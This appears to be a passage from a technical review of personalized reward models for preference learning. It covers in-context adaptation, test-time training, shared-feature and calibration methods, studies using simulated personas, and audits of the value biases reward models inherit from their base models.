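A developer can give a rater's comparisons to the reward model as *context*, together with the new answer, instead of compressing them into a vector. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) prove in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that a very simple model of this kind cannot adapt correctly to every new rater, however many comparisons it receives.

Their model has a single layer. It multiplies each past choice (+1 or −1) by the difference between the two answers, averages the results, and converts the average into a prediction using fixed multipliers learned in training. Suppose the answers in each pair differ by one page, and a rater's score for an answer rises by θ points per page. A rater with θ = 1 chooses the longer answer 73 per cent of the time, so the average is 0.46. A rater with θ = 4 chooses it 98 per cent of the time, so the average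 is 0.96. Recovering θ requires a multiplier of 2.16 for the first rater and 4.15 for the second. A model that has learned 2.16 would predict that the second rater picks the longer answer 89 per cent of the time. When answers differ in several features, this makes a rater's strong and weak preferences look more alike, so the model can also predict the wrong choice.

Sun and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish the conclusion in their introduction that adaptation from choices alone is impossible even with more expressive models. The limitation comes from the single layer. In the example, an average of 0.96 can only come from θ = 4, so a model able to compute a curve instead of a straight line could recover θ.

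Their remedy is to record how long each choice takes. They assume that a person accumulates evidence for one answer or the other, at a rate equal to the score gap and with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold. For a score gap g, this gives

average choice = tanh(g/2) and average time = tanh(g/2) / (2g)

The function tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1. Dividing the average choice by the average time cancels the tanh and leaves 2g, which a single layer can handle. But the averages must come from many people with identical preferences answering the same question. Reading time could also interfere, since a long chatbot answer takes longer to judge regardless of what the rater thinks of it.

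The researchers tested the idea on simulated raters, using the small language model GPT-2 alongside the single-layer model. Response times raised GPT-2's accuracy from 69.4 to 87.5 per cent on raters unlike those in training, but lowered it from 92.5 to 90.5 per cent on raters like those in training. They also tested the idea on recorded food choices by 42 people. With 16 past choices as context, response times raised accuracy from 63.1 to 70.5 per cent for people held out of training.

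Wang and colleagues tested larger reward models that receive past comparisons as text by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in those comparisons. They kept only cases where every simulated rater consistent with the new labels would make the opposite choice on the test pair, so a model that used the comparisons correctly should have reversed its prediction. On average, the models did so in only 14 per cent of the cases they had originally got right.

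Yet the models had used the context heavily in training. With it, a Llama model correctly predicted 99.8 per cent of its training choices on UF-P-2, but only 51.9 per cent of the test choices. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as recognising particular questions. Explicitly telling the models to attend to the labels did not consistently help. The rate of reversed predictions rose from 7 to 9 per cent on UF-P-2 and fell from 21 to 8 per cent on UF-P-4.

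### Updating weights at test time

Wang and colleagues therefore build the labels into the model itself. Their method, Preference-Aligned Test-Time Training (P-TTT), makes a temporary copy of some of the reward model's weights for each rater and adjusts it after every comparison:

W_new = W + η · v ( k⁺ − k⁻ )ᵀ

W is a table of weights. The lists k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers, v is a learned direction associated with high scores, and η sets the size of the step. In a simplified analysis with one layer, the rater's comparisons change the score of a new answer with representation k by

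a · Σ_i ( k_i⁺ − k_i⁻ ) · k

where a is a constant. An answer gains to the extent that it resembles the chosen answers more than the rejected ones.

Suppose k records only length and formality, a is 0.5, and a rater chooses a three-page answer over an equally formal one-page answer. The difference is (2, 0), so each page of a new answer adds one point and formality adds nothing. Reversing the label would make each page subtract a point. The adjustments are summed, so a second such choice doubles the effect, whereas the averaging formula that Kalra and colleagues use for P3L would leave it unchanged.

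When the labels were swapped, P-TTT reversed its prediction 78 per cent of the time. It was also faster than keeping the comparisons in the context, because the model no longer had to process them with each new answer. The table gives pairwise accuracy for a one-billion-parameter Llama model with four comparisons per rater. Meta reward modelling, the strongest of the other methods, represents each rater's preferences as a mixture of shared reward functions.

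| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 49.9% | 58.5% | 50.0% |
| VPL | 50.2% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| SPL | 50.6% | 59.2% | 50.1% |
| Comparisons as context | 51.9% | 60.1% | 56.0% |
| Meta reward modelling | 70.7% | 62.3% | 57.4% |
| P-TTT | 74.5% | 64.6% | 62.5% |

These figures are not comparable with Kim and Kim's. The pooled model scores about 50 per cent on UF-P-2 here and 62 per cent in Kim and Kim's tests, which suggests that Wang and colleagues' version of the dataset consists almost entirely of pairs on which the two types of rater disagree. SPL's advantage had already shrunk to about a point in Kim and Kim's own test with two to four comparisons, which makes its poor result here less surprising. Half the PersonalLLM test cases come from 100 raters used in training and half from 20 new ones, so that column doesn't show how well any method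 handles new raters.

A high score on these benchmarks shows that a method can recover differences between raters that researchers put into the data. This is a useful minimum, because a method that misses such clear differences is unlikely to find subtler ones. But the benchmarks cannot show that people differ in the same way, since nobody observed one group of people who always choose the more honest answer and another who always choose the more helpful one. Among the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues catalogued for *Diverging Preferences*, the most common cause was the amount of detail.

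Simulated raters are also unrealistically consistent. If two types always disagree and never waver, one comparison can tell them apart, provided the model can recognise which answer suits which type. The 68 per cent rate of repeated choices in the small memory study would fit people who choose their favoured answer 80 per cent of the time. After four comparisons from such a rater, even a perfect method would identify the right type about 90 per cent of the time and could predict only 74 per cent of the rater's next choices.

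### Stating the criterion in words

A reward model can also receive a written description of what matters to the rater. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, call this a context-aware reward model. They divide its possible error into two parts:

| Δ − Δ̂(ĉ) | ≤ | Δ − Δ̂(c) | + | Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ) |

Δ is the true score gap between two answers, and Δ̂ is the model's estimate of it. The rater's actual criterion is c, and ĉ is the developer's guess. The estimate's error has two parts. The first is the model's error when it has the right criterion, and the second is the effect of giving it the wrong one. If a model applies criteria well, the remaining problem is finding out which criterion the rater has in mind.

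To test the first part, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write pairs of answers together with two criteria that lead to opposite choices. For a prompt asking for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one criterion favours an answer about nutrition and history, and the other favours one about the food industry. Each answer wins equally often, so a model that ignores the criterion cannot score above 50 per cent. In a check of 100 examples, people agreed with the intended choice 97 per cent of the time.

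An existing seven-billion-parameter reward model chose correctly 86.7 per cent of the time when given the criterion. Further training on similar examples raised this to 98.5 per cent. On a separate data set, where the instructions given to a chatbot served as the criterion, the same training raised accuracy from 67.9 to 78.7 per cent.

Models still sometimes ignored a criterion that conflicted with their usual judgement. When told to rate bad answers highly, a model should rarely have picked the answer people normally prefer, but the specially trained model picked it 29 per cent of the time on one data set and 52 per cent on another.

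For the second part, the researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to write five fictional user profiles and to choose between answers as each user would. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to reconstruct each profile from a sample of those choices, and the specially trained reward model used the reconstruction to predict the user's other choices. Accuracy averaged 53 per cent with no profile, 64 per cent with a profile inferred from two choices, 70 per cent with one inferred from eight, 76 per cent with one inferred from 32, and 80 per cent with the original profile.

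Unlike a rater vector, a written profile has the advantage that the rater can read and correct it. But the same language model created the profiles, made the choices and inferred the profiles from those choices. The experiment therefore measures how well the model can describe its own role-playing, and its descriptions might be much less accurate for a person whose taste is hard to put into words.

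### Unequal accuracy across simulated people

Developers also use simulated raters to produce training labels, by giving a language model a person's profile and asking which answer that person would choose. The labels may be good on average but poor for some people. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, measured this for fictional people, or *personas*, from four regions. A language model with four billion weights predicted the probability of each choice, and the researchers scored each persona's labels as

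100 × ( 1 − average squared error of the predicted probability )

Perfect labels would score 100, and predicting 50 per cent every time, which requires no knowledge of the person, would score 75. The average persona scored between 81.3 and 81.9, depending on the region, while the worst-fitted tenth averaged between 77.1 and 77.9. The worst-fitted tenth therefore improved on the 75-point baseline by only 30 to 45 per cent as much as the average persona did.

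Some of this gap is inevitable, because chance alone would make the scores uneven, and the lowest tenth of uneven scores always lies below the mean. The choices that Ding and colleagues treated as correct were also synthetic, so the gap reflects how well one program reproduces another's role-playing. Measuring the gap for real people would require choices made by real people.

In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model for each of 14 simulated personas to predict its ratings from the scores of ten automatic evaluators. The models explained 69 per cent of the variation in the student persona's ratings but only 44 per cent in the child persona's. The researchers suspect that some personas rated less consistently than others, which would make their ratings harder to predict whatever their preferences.

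Ding and colleagues' method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition, decides which AI-made labels to replace with a person's own answers when the budget covers only some of them. It estimates the error in each label by comparing it with the predictions of three other language models. The priority of a comparison is then approximately proportional to

estimated error × w × ( U + 0.5 )^(ρ − 1)

U is the current quality of the persona's labels on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is a weight that developers can raise for a group they want to favour. With ρ = 1, the priority does not depend on label quality. Lower values of ρ give higher priority to personas whose labels are poor.

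In simulations that replaced 20 per cent of the labels, the method raised the score of the worst-fitted tenth to about 87 points, compared with about 82 when the labels to replace were chosen at random. The new labels count as free of error, so any replacement raises the score, but the difference between 87 and 82 comes from a better choice of which labels to replace. Language models trained on the mixture of old and new labels also predicted new choices better. On average, they gained 75 to 86 per cent of the improvement that replacing every label would have brought.

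Most of the gain for the worst-fitted personas came from finding the labels most likely to be wrong. Favouring poorly fitted personas contributed little. With equal weights for all groups, lowering ρ from 1 to −5 raised the result for the worst-fitted tenth by less than 0.3 points. The effect was small because, even at ρ = −5, the formula gives a persona with a label quality of 0.77 only about 26 per cent more priority than one at 0.82.

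## Experiments on the recorded judgements of identified people

Researchers choose how simulated raters differ. To test whether real people differ in ways that a reward model can learn, researchers need to know which person made each judgement.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes the possible benefit of knowing the rater as a game. A player picks one of two answers, and a randomly drawn user then accepts or rejects it. A player who doesn't know who the user is does best by always picking the more popular answer. A player who knows in advance can do at least as well, and sometimes much better. In the divided population from the earlier 60–40 example, a model given the rater's identity could be right every time, while a pooled model is right at most 60 per cent of the time. In the hesitant population, both are limited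 to 60 per cent. If a model predicts new choices better because it is given the rater's identity, this is therefore evidence of lasting differences between people.

### The PRISM data set

Much of the evidence comes from PRISM, a collection of 68,371 ratings by 1,500 English-speaking people in 75 countries. Each rating carries a pseudonymous identifier linked to a detailed profile of the rater (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). Participants first answered a survey, which asked them to describe in a few sentences how an AI system should behave. They then talked to language models about topics they chose and scored the answers. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that uses the data, each conversation continued after the first turn with the model the participant had rated highest, and the participant scored two of that model's answers at every later turn. Developers turn the scores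 into comparisons by treating the higher-rated answer as the chosen one.

PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so they did not judge the same pairs of answers. For example, one participant might ask mostly about politics and prefer cautious answers, while another asks for recipes and prefers confident ones. They may have different tastes, or both may want caution on politics and confidence in recipes. Learning separate preferences for each participant would improve predictions in either case. Better predictions on PRISM are therefore weaker evidence of differing tastes than better predictions on shared questions.

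A second source, Reddit TL;DR, contains about 4,000 comparisons of Reddit post summaries from each of 40 paid workers. It covers far fewer people than the first source and only one task, but it has many more judgements from each person.

### Earlier models of individual annotators

Models that predict each annotator's label existed before rater-conditioned reward models, mostly for subjective tasks such as recognising toxic comments. Xu and Jurgens describe two main designs. In one, all annotators share a network that processes the text, but each has a separate output layer. This works poorly when there are thousands of annotators with few labels each. The other represents each annotator by a vector, as variational preference learning does, and works better with sparse labels.

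Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses the second design. It combines vectors for the text, the annotator and the annotator's demographic group to predict how each person would vote. A developer then chooses who sits on a jury and uses the jury's predicted votes. For instance, the developer could give half the seats to members of the group that a comment is about. A pooled model also gives some people more influence than others, but their influence depends on how many labels they happened to supply.

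Records of individuals can threaten their privacy, so *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) uses only the annotator's group and the group that the text targets. Its model adds a component for each group rather than each pair of groups, so ten annotator groups and ten target groups need 20 components instead of 100. But the model makes the same prediction for all annotators in the same group, and demographic groups explain little of the variation in many preferences.

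### Personal weights on shared features

Three research groups independently proposed much the same design for reward models in 2025. It gives rater h the score

r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y) = Σ_k w_hk · φ_k(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is the same list of answer features for every rater, and w_h is the rater's own list of weights, which serves as the rater vector.

Suppose the features are concision and warmth. Answer A has the values (0.9, 0.2), and answer B has (0.3, 0.8).

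| Weights on concision and warmth | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: (2, 0.5) | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Second rater: (0.5, 2) | 0.85 | 1.75 |
| Average of the two: (1.25, 1.25) | 1.375 | 1.375 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first rater chooses A 71 per cent of the time and the second chooses it 29 per cent of the time. The averaged weights give a tie, which matches the combined vote but not either rater's preferences.

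A network learns the features and the training raters' weights together by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss over all the raters' choices, so nobody has to name or measure the features. For a new user, the program keeps the features fixed and estimates only the weights. This is ordinary logistic regression, which is fast and doesn't get stuck in suboptimal solutions.

The learned features may not correspond to anything as clear as concision. In *PReF*, the method from *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), many combinations of features and weights give identical predictions. For example, the two features above could be replaced by their sum and their difference. The sum is 1.1 for both answers, and the difference is 0.7 for A and −0.5 for B. With weights of 1.25 and 0.75, the first rater's scores are still 1.9 for A and 1.0 for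 B. Shenfeld and colleagues limit the size of the weights to make training more stable, and have GPT-4 suggest a name for each feature afterwards.

PReF also chooses which questions to ask a new user. The pair A and B shows only whether the user values concision more than warmth, because the two qualities add up to the same total in both answers. The next question should compare answers with different totals. In general, PReF chooses a pair whose feature difference lies in the direction where the user's weights are most uncertain. In tests with simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

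*LoRe*, by Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), learns a small set of shared scores from the internal representations of an existing reward model. Each rater's weights on these scores cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so a feature that some people like and others dislike needs two opposite scores, as in Kalra and colleagues' method.

It matters that the features come from data that identify the raters. Barreto and colleagues also tried training a pooled model and then refitting only its last layer for each user. On 500 new simulated users, this did no better than the pooled model, while their shared-feature model predicted about 70 per cent of choices from ten comparisons per user. The example shows how refitting only the last layer can fail. A pooled model needs only the sum of concision and warmth to predict the combined vote, and if it discards the difference between them, no personal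 weight on the sum can separate A from B.

### Experts for different kinds of prompt

A *mixture-of-experts* reward model also adds up several scores, but sets the weights according to the prompt:

r(x, y) = Σ_k π_k(x) · r_k(x, y)

Each r_k is the score from one component, or expert, and π_k(x) is the weight that a small network called the router gives it. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, found that standard training spreads the weights almost evenly, whatever the prompt, and produces experts that behave alike. They added three terms to the loss. The first rewards the router for relying on few experts for a given prompt, the second rewards it for using all the experts across prompts, and the third penalises experts whose score gaps are correlated.

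They tested this on human preference data about academic, professional, cooking and fiction questions, without giving the model the categories. On average, 85 per cent of the prompts to which an expert responded most strongly came from its main category, compared with 61 per cent under standard training. But pairwise accuracy fell from 72.9 to 70.2 per cent, slightly below the 70.7 per cent of a model with a single score.

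The researchers personalise the model by retraining the router on a user's comparisons. With 50 comparisons, accuracy on the RPR data set rose by 25.8 points, but by only 9.6 points when the experts came from standard training. RPR contains the same kind of synthetic answer pairs that Pitis and colleagues used, so the preferences in this test are written criteria, not the tastes of particular people. Before adaptation, the router receives only the prompt and treats two raters who disagree about the same answers identically, so its experts may separate subjects well but not tastes.

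### The number and diversity of raters

A developer with a fixed budget can collect many comparisons from a few people or a few comparisons from many. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on how far a model's average loss on the training data can lie from its average loss on the whole population. With m raters and n comparisons from each, the bound depends mainly on

( V_between + V_within / n ) / m

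V_within is the average variance of the loss within one rater's comparisons, and V_between is the variance of the average loss between raters. More comparisons per rater reduce only the error from V_within. If V_within is 0.04 and V_between is 0.01, then 100 comparisons from each of ten raters give an error variance of 0.00104, and the typical error is its square root, about 0.032. One comparison from each of 1,000 raters reduces the typical error to about 0.007.

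A sensible design needs several comparisons from each of many people, even though the bound, taken literally, favours a single comparison per rater. One comparison per rater would be poor data for learning shared features, because it would be no more informative than anonymous comparisons. The bound concerns how accurately developers can *estimate* a model's loss, and a model that cannot learn people's weights may have a high loss that they estimate very accurately.

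How the raters differ also affects how efficiently a shared-feature model can learn. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, May 2026) gives the condition that the users' weight vectors must together span every direction in the features that could change somebody's best answer. Suppose each rater gives concision and warmth equal weight, and the raters differ only in how large that weight is. The model can learn each answer's combined score on the two features from their choices, but not the separate scores. The separate scores don't affect anyone's best answer while everyone weights the two features equally, but they matter if the system must also serve someone who cares only about concision.

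Kang measures performance by *regret*, the reward that users lose when the system recommends something other than their best answer. If the condition holds, the total regret of a simple learner that always acts on its current estimates stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. If the condition fails, every learner in a broad class has a total regret that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions. The theorems assume a finite set of users and a clear gap between each user's best answer and the next, so they don't cover people who are almost indifferent between two good answers. Such near-indifference may be common with chatbots.

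### Gains over a pooled model

The table shows how many percentage points each method gained over a pooled model in predicting human choices. "Seen" raters supplied some of the data that trained the shared part of the model. "Unseen" raters supplied only the comparisons needed to estimate their own preferences. All the test comparisons were new. PAL, a method from 2024, represents a rater as a point in a space of answers and scores an answer by its distance from that point.

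| Data | Comparisons per rater (seen / unseen) | Method | Gain, seen raters | Gain, unseen raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 3.8 / 3.9 | VPL | +0.6 | −2.8 |
| PRISM | 3.8 / 3.9 | PAL | +6.8 | −2.0 |
| PRISM | 3.8 / 3.9 | LoRe | +7.0 | +10.0 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 100 / 50 | VPL | +3.6 | +2.1 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 100 / 50 | PAL | +4.1 | +4.9 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 100 / 50 | LoRe | +5.0 | +6.2 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 150 / 50 | VPL | +0.2 | −1.6 |
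| Reddit TL;DR | 150 / 50 | PAL | +1.2 | −0.5 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 150 / 50 | LoRe | +3.0 | +2.4 |

All these figures come from Bose and colleagues, who developed LoRe and averaged each result over 20 random splits of the data. Their PRISM experiment had 643 seen and 643 unseen raters. PAL did almost as well as LoRe for the seen raters but worse than the pooled model for the unseen ones, so a test on seen raters alone would not have shown this weakness.

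The most striking result is that LoRe predicted 71.0 per cent of unseen PRISM raters' choices after about four comparisons each, compared with 61.0 per cent for the pooled model. Greater flexibility in scoring answers can't explain the gain, because the pooled model could represent any single set of LoRe weights. But the pooled model was trained on only about 2,500 comparisons. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) trained a pooled model on 21,474 PRISM comparisons, and it reached 64.00 per cent accuracy on 278 unseen people. This result suggests that a better-trained pooled model would be harder to beat, but the two studies used different data splits and language models, so the gap between 64 and 71 per cent is not a reliable estimate of what personal weights add.

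The Reddit results suggest the same. When the number of comparisons per seen rater rose from 100 to 150, the pooled model gained three to four points and LoRe gained about one point or less. LoRe's advantage over the pooled model roughly halved, and VPL and PAL lost nearly all of theirs. The experiment used at most 150 of the roughly 2,000 training comparisons available for each rater. With all of them, the pooled model might have caught up, or LoRe might have learned finer differences between raters.

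A useful control would score each person's test comparisons with someone else's weights. If accuracy barely fell, the gain would have little to do with individual taste. Kang notes that the wider evidence is mixed, citing a 2025 study by Rezk and colleagues in which models without personalisation often matched or outperformed personalised ones.

Sorting people into groups has produced smaller gains. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, divided 21 Reddit TL;DR workers into two clusters and trained a reward model for each. The two models were right 53.2 and 52.7 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for a pooled model, and all three figures are close to guessing. They do not report the pooled model's accuracy within each cluster, so one cluster may simply have been easier to predict.

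Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether 28 volunteers preferred answers personalised with PReF. The personalisation used features that PReF had learned from simulated users. Each volunteer made 15 comparisons to set their weights on those features, then 15 more between a standard GPT-4o answer and a personalised version. They preferred the personalised version 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 57 to 77 per cent). The volunteers did not see answers adjusted to the average person's weights or to another volunteer's, so some of the improvement may come from changes that nearly everyone liked.

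### Calibrating raters

People also use rating scales differently. One participant may give a decent answer 80 out of 100 and another may give it 50, although both like it equally. PEBS, which Raj introduced in 2026, corrects for this by converting a pooled model's score into a prediction of each person's rating:

s_ji = α_j · r(x_ji) + β_j + noise

Here s_ji is the rating that person j gives to answer i, and r(x_ji) is the pooled score for that answer and its prompt. The offset β_j is high for generous raters, and the slope α_j is high for raters who spread their ratings widely.

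A line fitted to only a few ratings is unreliable, so PEBS moves each person's slope towards the population's:

α_j(shrunk) = ω_j · α_j(own) + (1 − ω_j) · α_pop, where ω_j = τ² / ( τ² + V_j )

The variance τ² measures how much people's true slopes differ, and V_j measures the uncertainty in this person's own estimate. Suppose the population slope is 5, this person's own estimate is 11, and τ² is 4. If V_j is 8, the weight ω_j is one third and the shrunk slope is 7. With four times as many equally informative ratings, V_j falls to 2, the weight rises to two thirds, and the shrunk slope becomes 9. PEBS shrinks the offsets in the same way.

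Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM participants, measuring the root-mean-square error of predicted ratings, which gives large mistakes extra weight. With one line for everybody, the error was 25.52 points out of 100. It fell to 23.73 with a separate line for each person and to 23.33 with shrinkage, a total reduction of 8.58 per cent. Most of the improvement came from using separate lines. Much of it remained when Raj shuffled the pooled scores so that they carried no information about the answers, because how generously a person usually rates still helps to predict their next rating.

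The method reduced errors by 9.66 per cent on the harm ratings in PluriHarms. But when Raj used models trained to predict how coherent an answer was, the correction worsened the predictions of two of three Llama-type models.

Calibration cannot separate people's tastes. For two answers A and B, the offset cancels:

s_jA − s_jB = α_j · ( r(A) − r(B) )

As long as α_j is positive, the answer with the higher pooled score also has the higher predicted rating for every person. In the example of concision and warmth, the averaged scores are tied, and no choice of offsets and slopes could make the first rater prefer A and the second prefer B. Raj proves this general point and confirms it on PRISM, where pairwise accuracy was 68.34 per cent both before and after shrinkage. (One of the 1,394 people had a slightly negative slope, too few to affect the result.)

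The slope can still matter when a developer uses the scores to train a language model. In the formula for π*, doubling a person's slope has the same effect as halving β, so the language model follows the pooled ranking more closely. Calibration also improved the Bradley-Terry loss by 5.7 per cent on average, although the loss on a typical comparison hardly changed. Raj attributes the gain to a minority of people with unusual offsets, but the slopes are the more likely cause, because an offset cancels when one person compares two answers.

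### Written profiles and personal examples

A model can use a written description of the rater instead of numbers. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to write a persona for each rater from that person's past choices, then adds the persona to the prompt. On PRISM and on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare anonymous chatbots, the personas clearly improved the predictions of language models acting as judges but only slightly improved those of trained reward models.

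Many people had made too few choices to base a persona on, so the researchers could supply one for only 59 per cent of the training comparisons in PRISM and 18 per cent in Chatbot Arena. Pitis and colleagues did not have this problem, because their simulated users made as many choices as the experiment needed.

In *PersonaJudge*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) show a language model examples of a person's own judgements instead of a summary. They recruited 32 trained annotators to judge pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness or harmlessness, and each person made 100 judgements per task. Annotators could prefer either answer or choose "neutral". The researchers also recorded how each person used the interface, and asked people to replay their decisions and explain them aloud.

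| Information about the person | Accuracy, harmlessness | Accuracy, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past judgements | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past judgements and interface records | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Past judgements and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| All three | 46.9% | 51.0% |

These figures are averages over four language models and several numbers of examples. The best single combination gained 9.9 points on harmlessness and 5.8 on helpfulness. Interface records made predictions worse, while spoken reasons helped, even though people's explanations of their choices can be unreliable. He and colleagues also ran a control that the shared-feature experiments lacked, in which they gave the language models examples from a different person. These examples helped far less, so the models were using something specific to the individual.

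The method may have learned people's habits of judging more than their taste in answers. It did no better than always predicting whichever of the three responses a person gave most often. Among the ten people who did both tasks, those who often chose "neutral" on one also tended to choose it on the other, with a correlation of 0.73. On the judgements where a person departed from the group, the method was right about 36 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing among three options. A few examples can show that someone often declines to choose without showing which answer that person will prefer. Prolific's participants similarly had recurring styles of voting.

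## Audits of finished reward models and a trial with returning raters

Developers often use a released reward model to train chatbots for people who took no part in the rating, so it matters whose opinions the model's scores resemble, not only how well they predict its own raters' choices. Several research groups have compared the scores of released reward models with surveys and other records of human opinion. *PRISM-X* instead returned to PRISM's original raters and asked them to judge language models trained on their earlier choices.

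### Reward scores and survey answers

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, audited seven open reward models. The main test used OpinionQA, a set of 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans. For each question q, Elle scored every possible answer c and converted the scores into shares:

share of answer c = e^( r(q, c) ) / Σ e^( r(q, c′) ), summing over all the possible answers c′

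With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Elle then compared these shares with the real ones, both for all respondents and for 60 demographic groups, using this measure of alignment:

average over questions of [ 1 − (distance between the two sets of shares) / (largest possible distance) ]

A value of 1 means a perfect match. When the answers have a natural order, the distance depends on how many respondents would have to change their answer and by how many steps.

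Alignment depended more on the reward model than on the demographic group. In a similar test on PRISM, the seven models' alignment with participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. But ranking the groups by alignment gave similar orders across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between pairs of models on OpinionQA. People from the American South and people with less formal education ranked near the top, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked lower.

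This ordering may partly reflect how evenly a group's answers are spread. Suppose 60 per cent of a group answer yes to a question and the rest answer no. A reward model that gives both answers the same score implies a 50–50 split, so its alignment is 0.9. One that scores yes three points higher implies a 95–5 split, so its alignment is only 0.65, although it scores the majority's answer higher. Models that give answers similar scores therefore do well on this measure, especially for evenly divided groups. People with extreme political views are probably less divided on political questions, which would lower their alignment with any such model.

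Elle also tried adding a description of the target group to the prompt. The effects were small, and most models matched a group better without the description. Elle gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested two trained reward models and four language models acting as judges. GPT-4o wrote pairs of answers that differed on the two World Values Survey dimensions behind Community Alignment, then rewrote them in different styles, such as warm or cold. Without information about the user, the models strongly favoured secular answers and moderately favoured self-expressive ones. For instance, they tended to choose answers that gave God little importance and showed little national pride. Only 29 per cent of about 94,000 survey respondents were both secular and self-expressive, while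 41 per cent were traditional and more concerned with economic and physical security.

Ghate and colleagues then supplied a full user profile, with about 200 statements about values and four about style. Even the best model chose the right answer less than 75 per cent of the time. The researchers contrast this with near-perfect accuracy when the profile contains only the relevant statements. But they had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly with that information, so the near-perfect result followed from how they selected the conversations. When a user's values favoured one answer and their preferred style favoured the other, the models chose the answer that matched the style more often, by an average of 33 percentage points.

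### Values inherited from the base model

A mismatch between a reward model and the public could come from raters who were unlike the public, from rater instructions that favoured certain answers, or from the *base model*, the language model that the developer turned into a reward model.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten leading reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" (A token is a word or a fragment of one.) Some of the models were built on Google's Gemma and the others on Meta's Llama. One developer had released a version on each. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to forms of "love", while the Llama version ranked "freedom" first.

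The researchers also compared the models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.29 between a model and the visitors and 0.55 between two models. Without ties, this would mean agreement on about 65 and 78 per cent of pairs, respectively. The visitors ranked "Universe" first, but its average rank across the models was 320th. "Black people" came about 203rd for the visitors and 6,591st for the models, out of more than 7,000 items. The researchers suspect that the training data contained identity terms mainly in harmful answers that raters had rejected.

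The website's visitors chose to take part and may not represent the public. They also answered a looser question, "Which do you rank higher?" The figure of 0.29 is therefore a poor estimate of how much reward models differ from people in general. The evidence on base models was also tentative, because their effect was only marginally significant after the researchers controlled for each model's size, developer and leaderboard position.

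Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested the base model's influence directly. They used a psychological word list that separates *agency* (words such as "success" and "skills") from *communion* (such as "friends" and "relationships"). Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were medium-sized, and the pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing.

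The researchers then trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model. Both learned from the same comparisons with the same training settings, so the raters could not have caused any difference between the results. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. On another data set, largely removing the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more.

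The same difference was already present in the language models before reward training. Llama gave agency words higher probabilities than Gemma did, both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the original versions trained only to predict text. Christian and colleagues also compared the two families using DPO's formula for the implicit reward, with Llama as the trained model and Gemma as the reference. They weighted the formula's logarithm by the answer's average probability under the two models, so that words neither model would produce could not dominate the result. "Freedom" scored higher than "love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model.

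When an answer is unlike those the raters saw, a reward model's score depends more on what the network learned in earlier training. Raters have probably seldom had to choose between "freedom" and "love", so the one-word test mostly measures how a reward model extrapolates. The effect may be smaller for the long answers that reward models usually score. The researchers also trained only a limited set of added weights, and training every weight might have removed more of the difference.

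Even so, 100,000 comparisons is a lot of data by the standards of this field, and MultiPref has only about a tenth as many pairs. More data also may not always remove the differences between reward models built on different language models. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family of language models, still differed from those built on Llama or Gemma after 100,000 comparisons. Llama- and Gemma-based models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also still differed from each other, although that team's method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities.

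Raters' labels can still cause a mismatch. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) trained standard reward models on labels with a gender bias, and the models largely reproduced it. An audit that only compares a finished model's scores with a survey cannot show whether a bias came from the labels or the base model. To separate the two, researchers would need to train several base models on the same comparisons and one base model on comparisons from different raters.

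### The PRISM-X trial

For *PRISM-X*, published in May 2026, 530 of PRISM's 1,500 participants returned about two years after giving their original ratings. Each compared four language models without knowing which was which.

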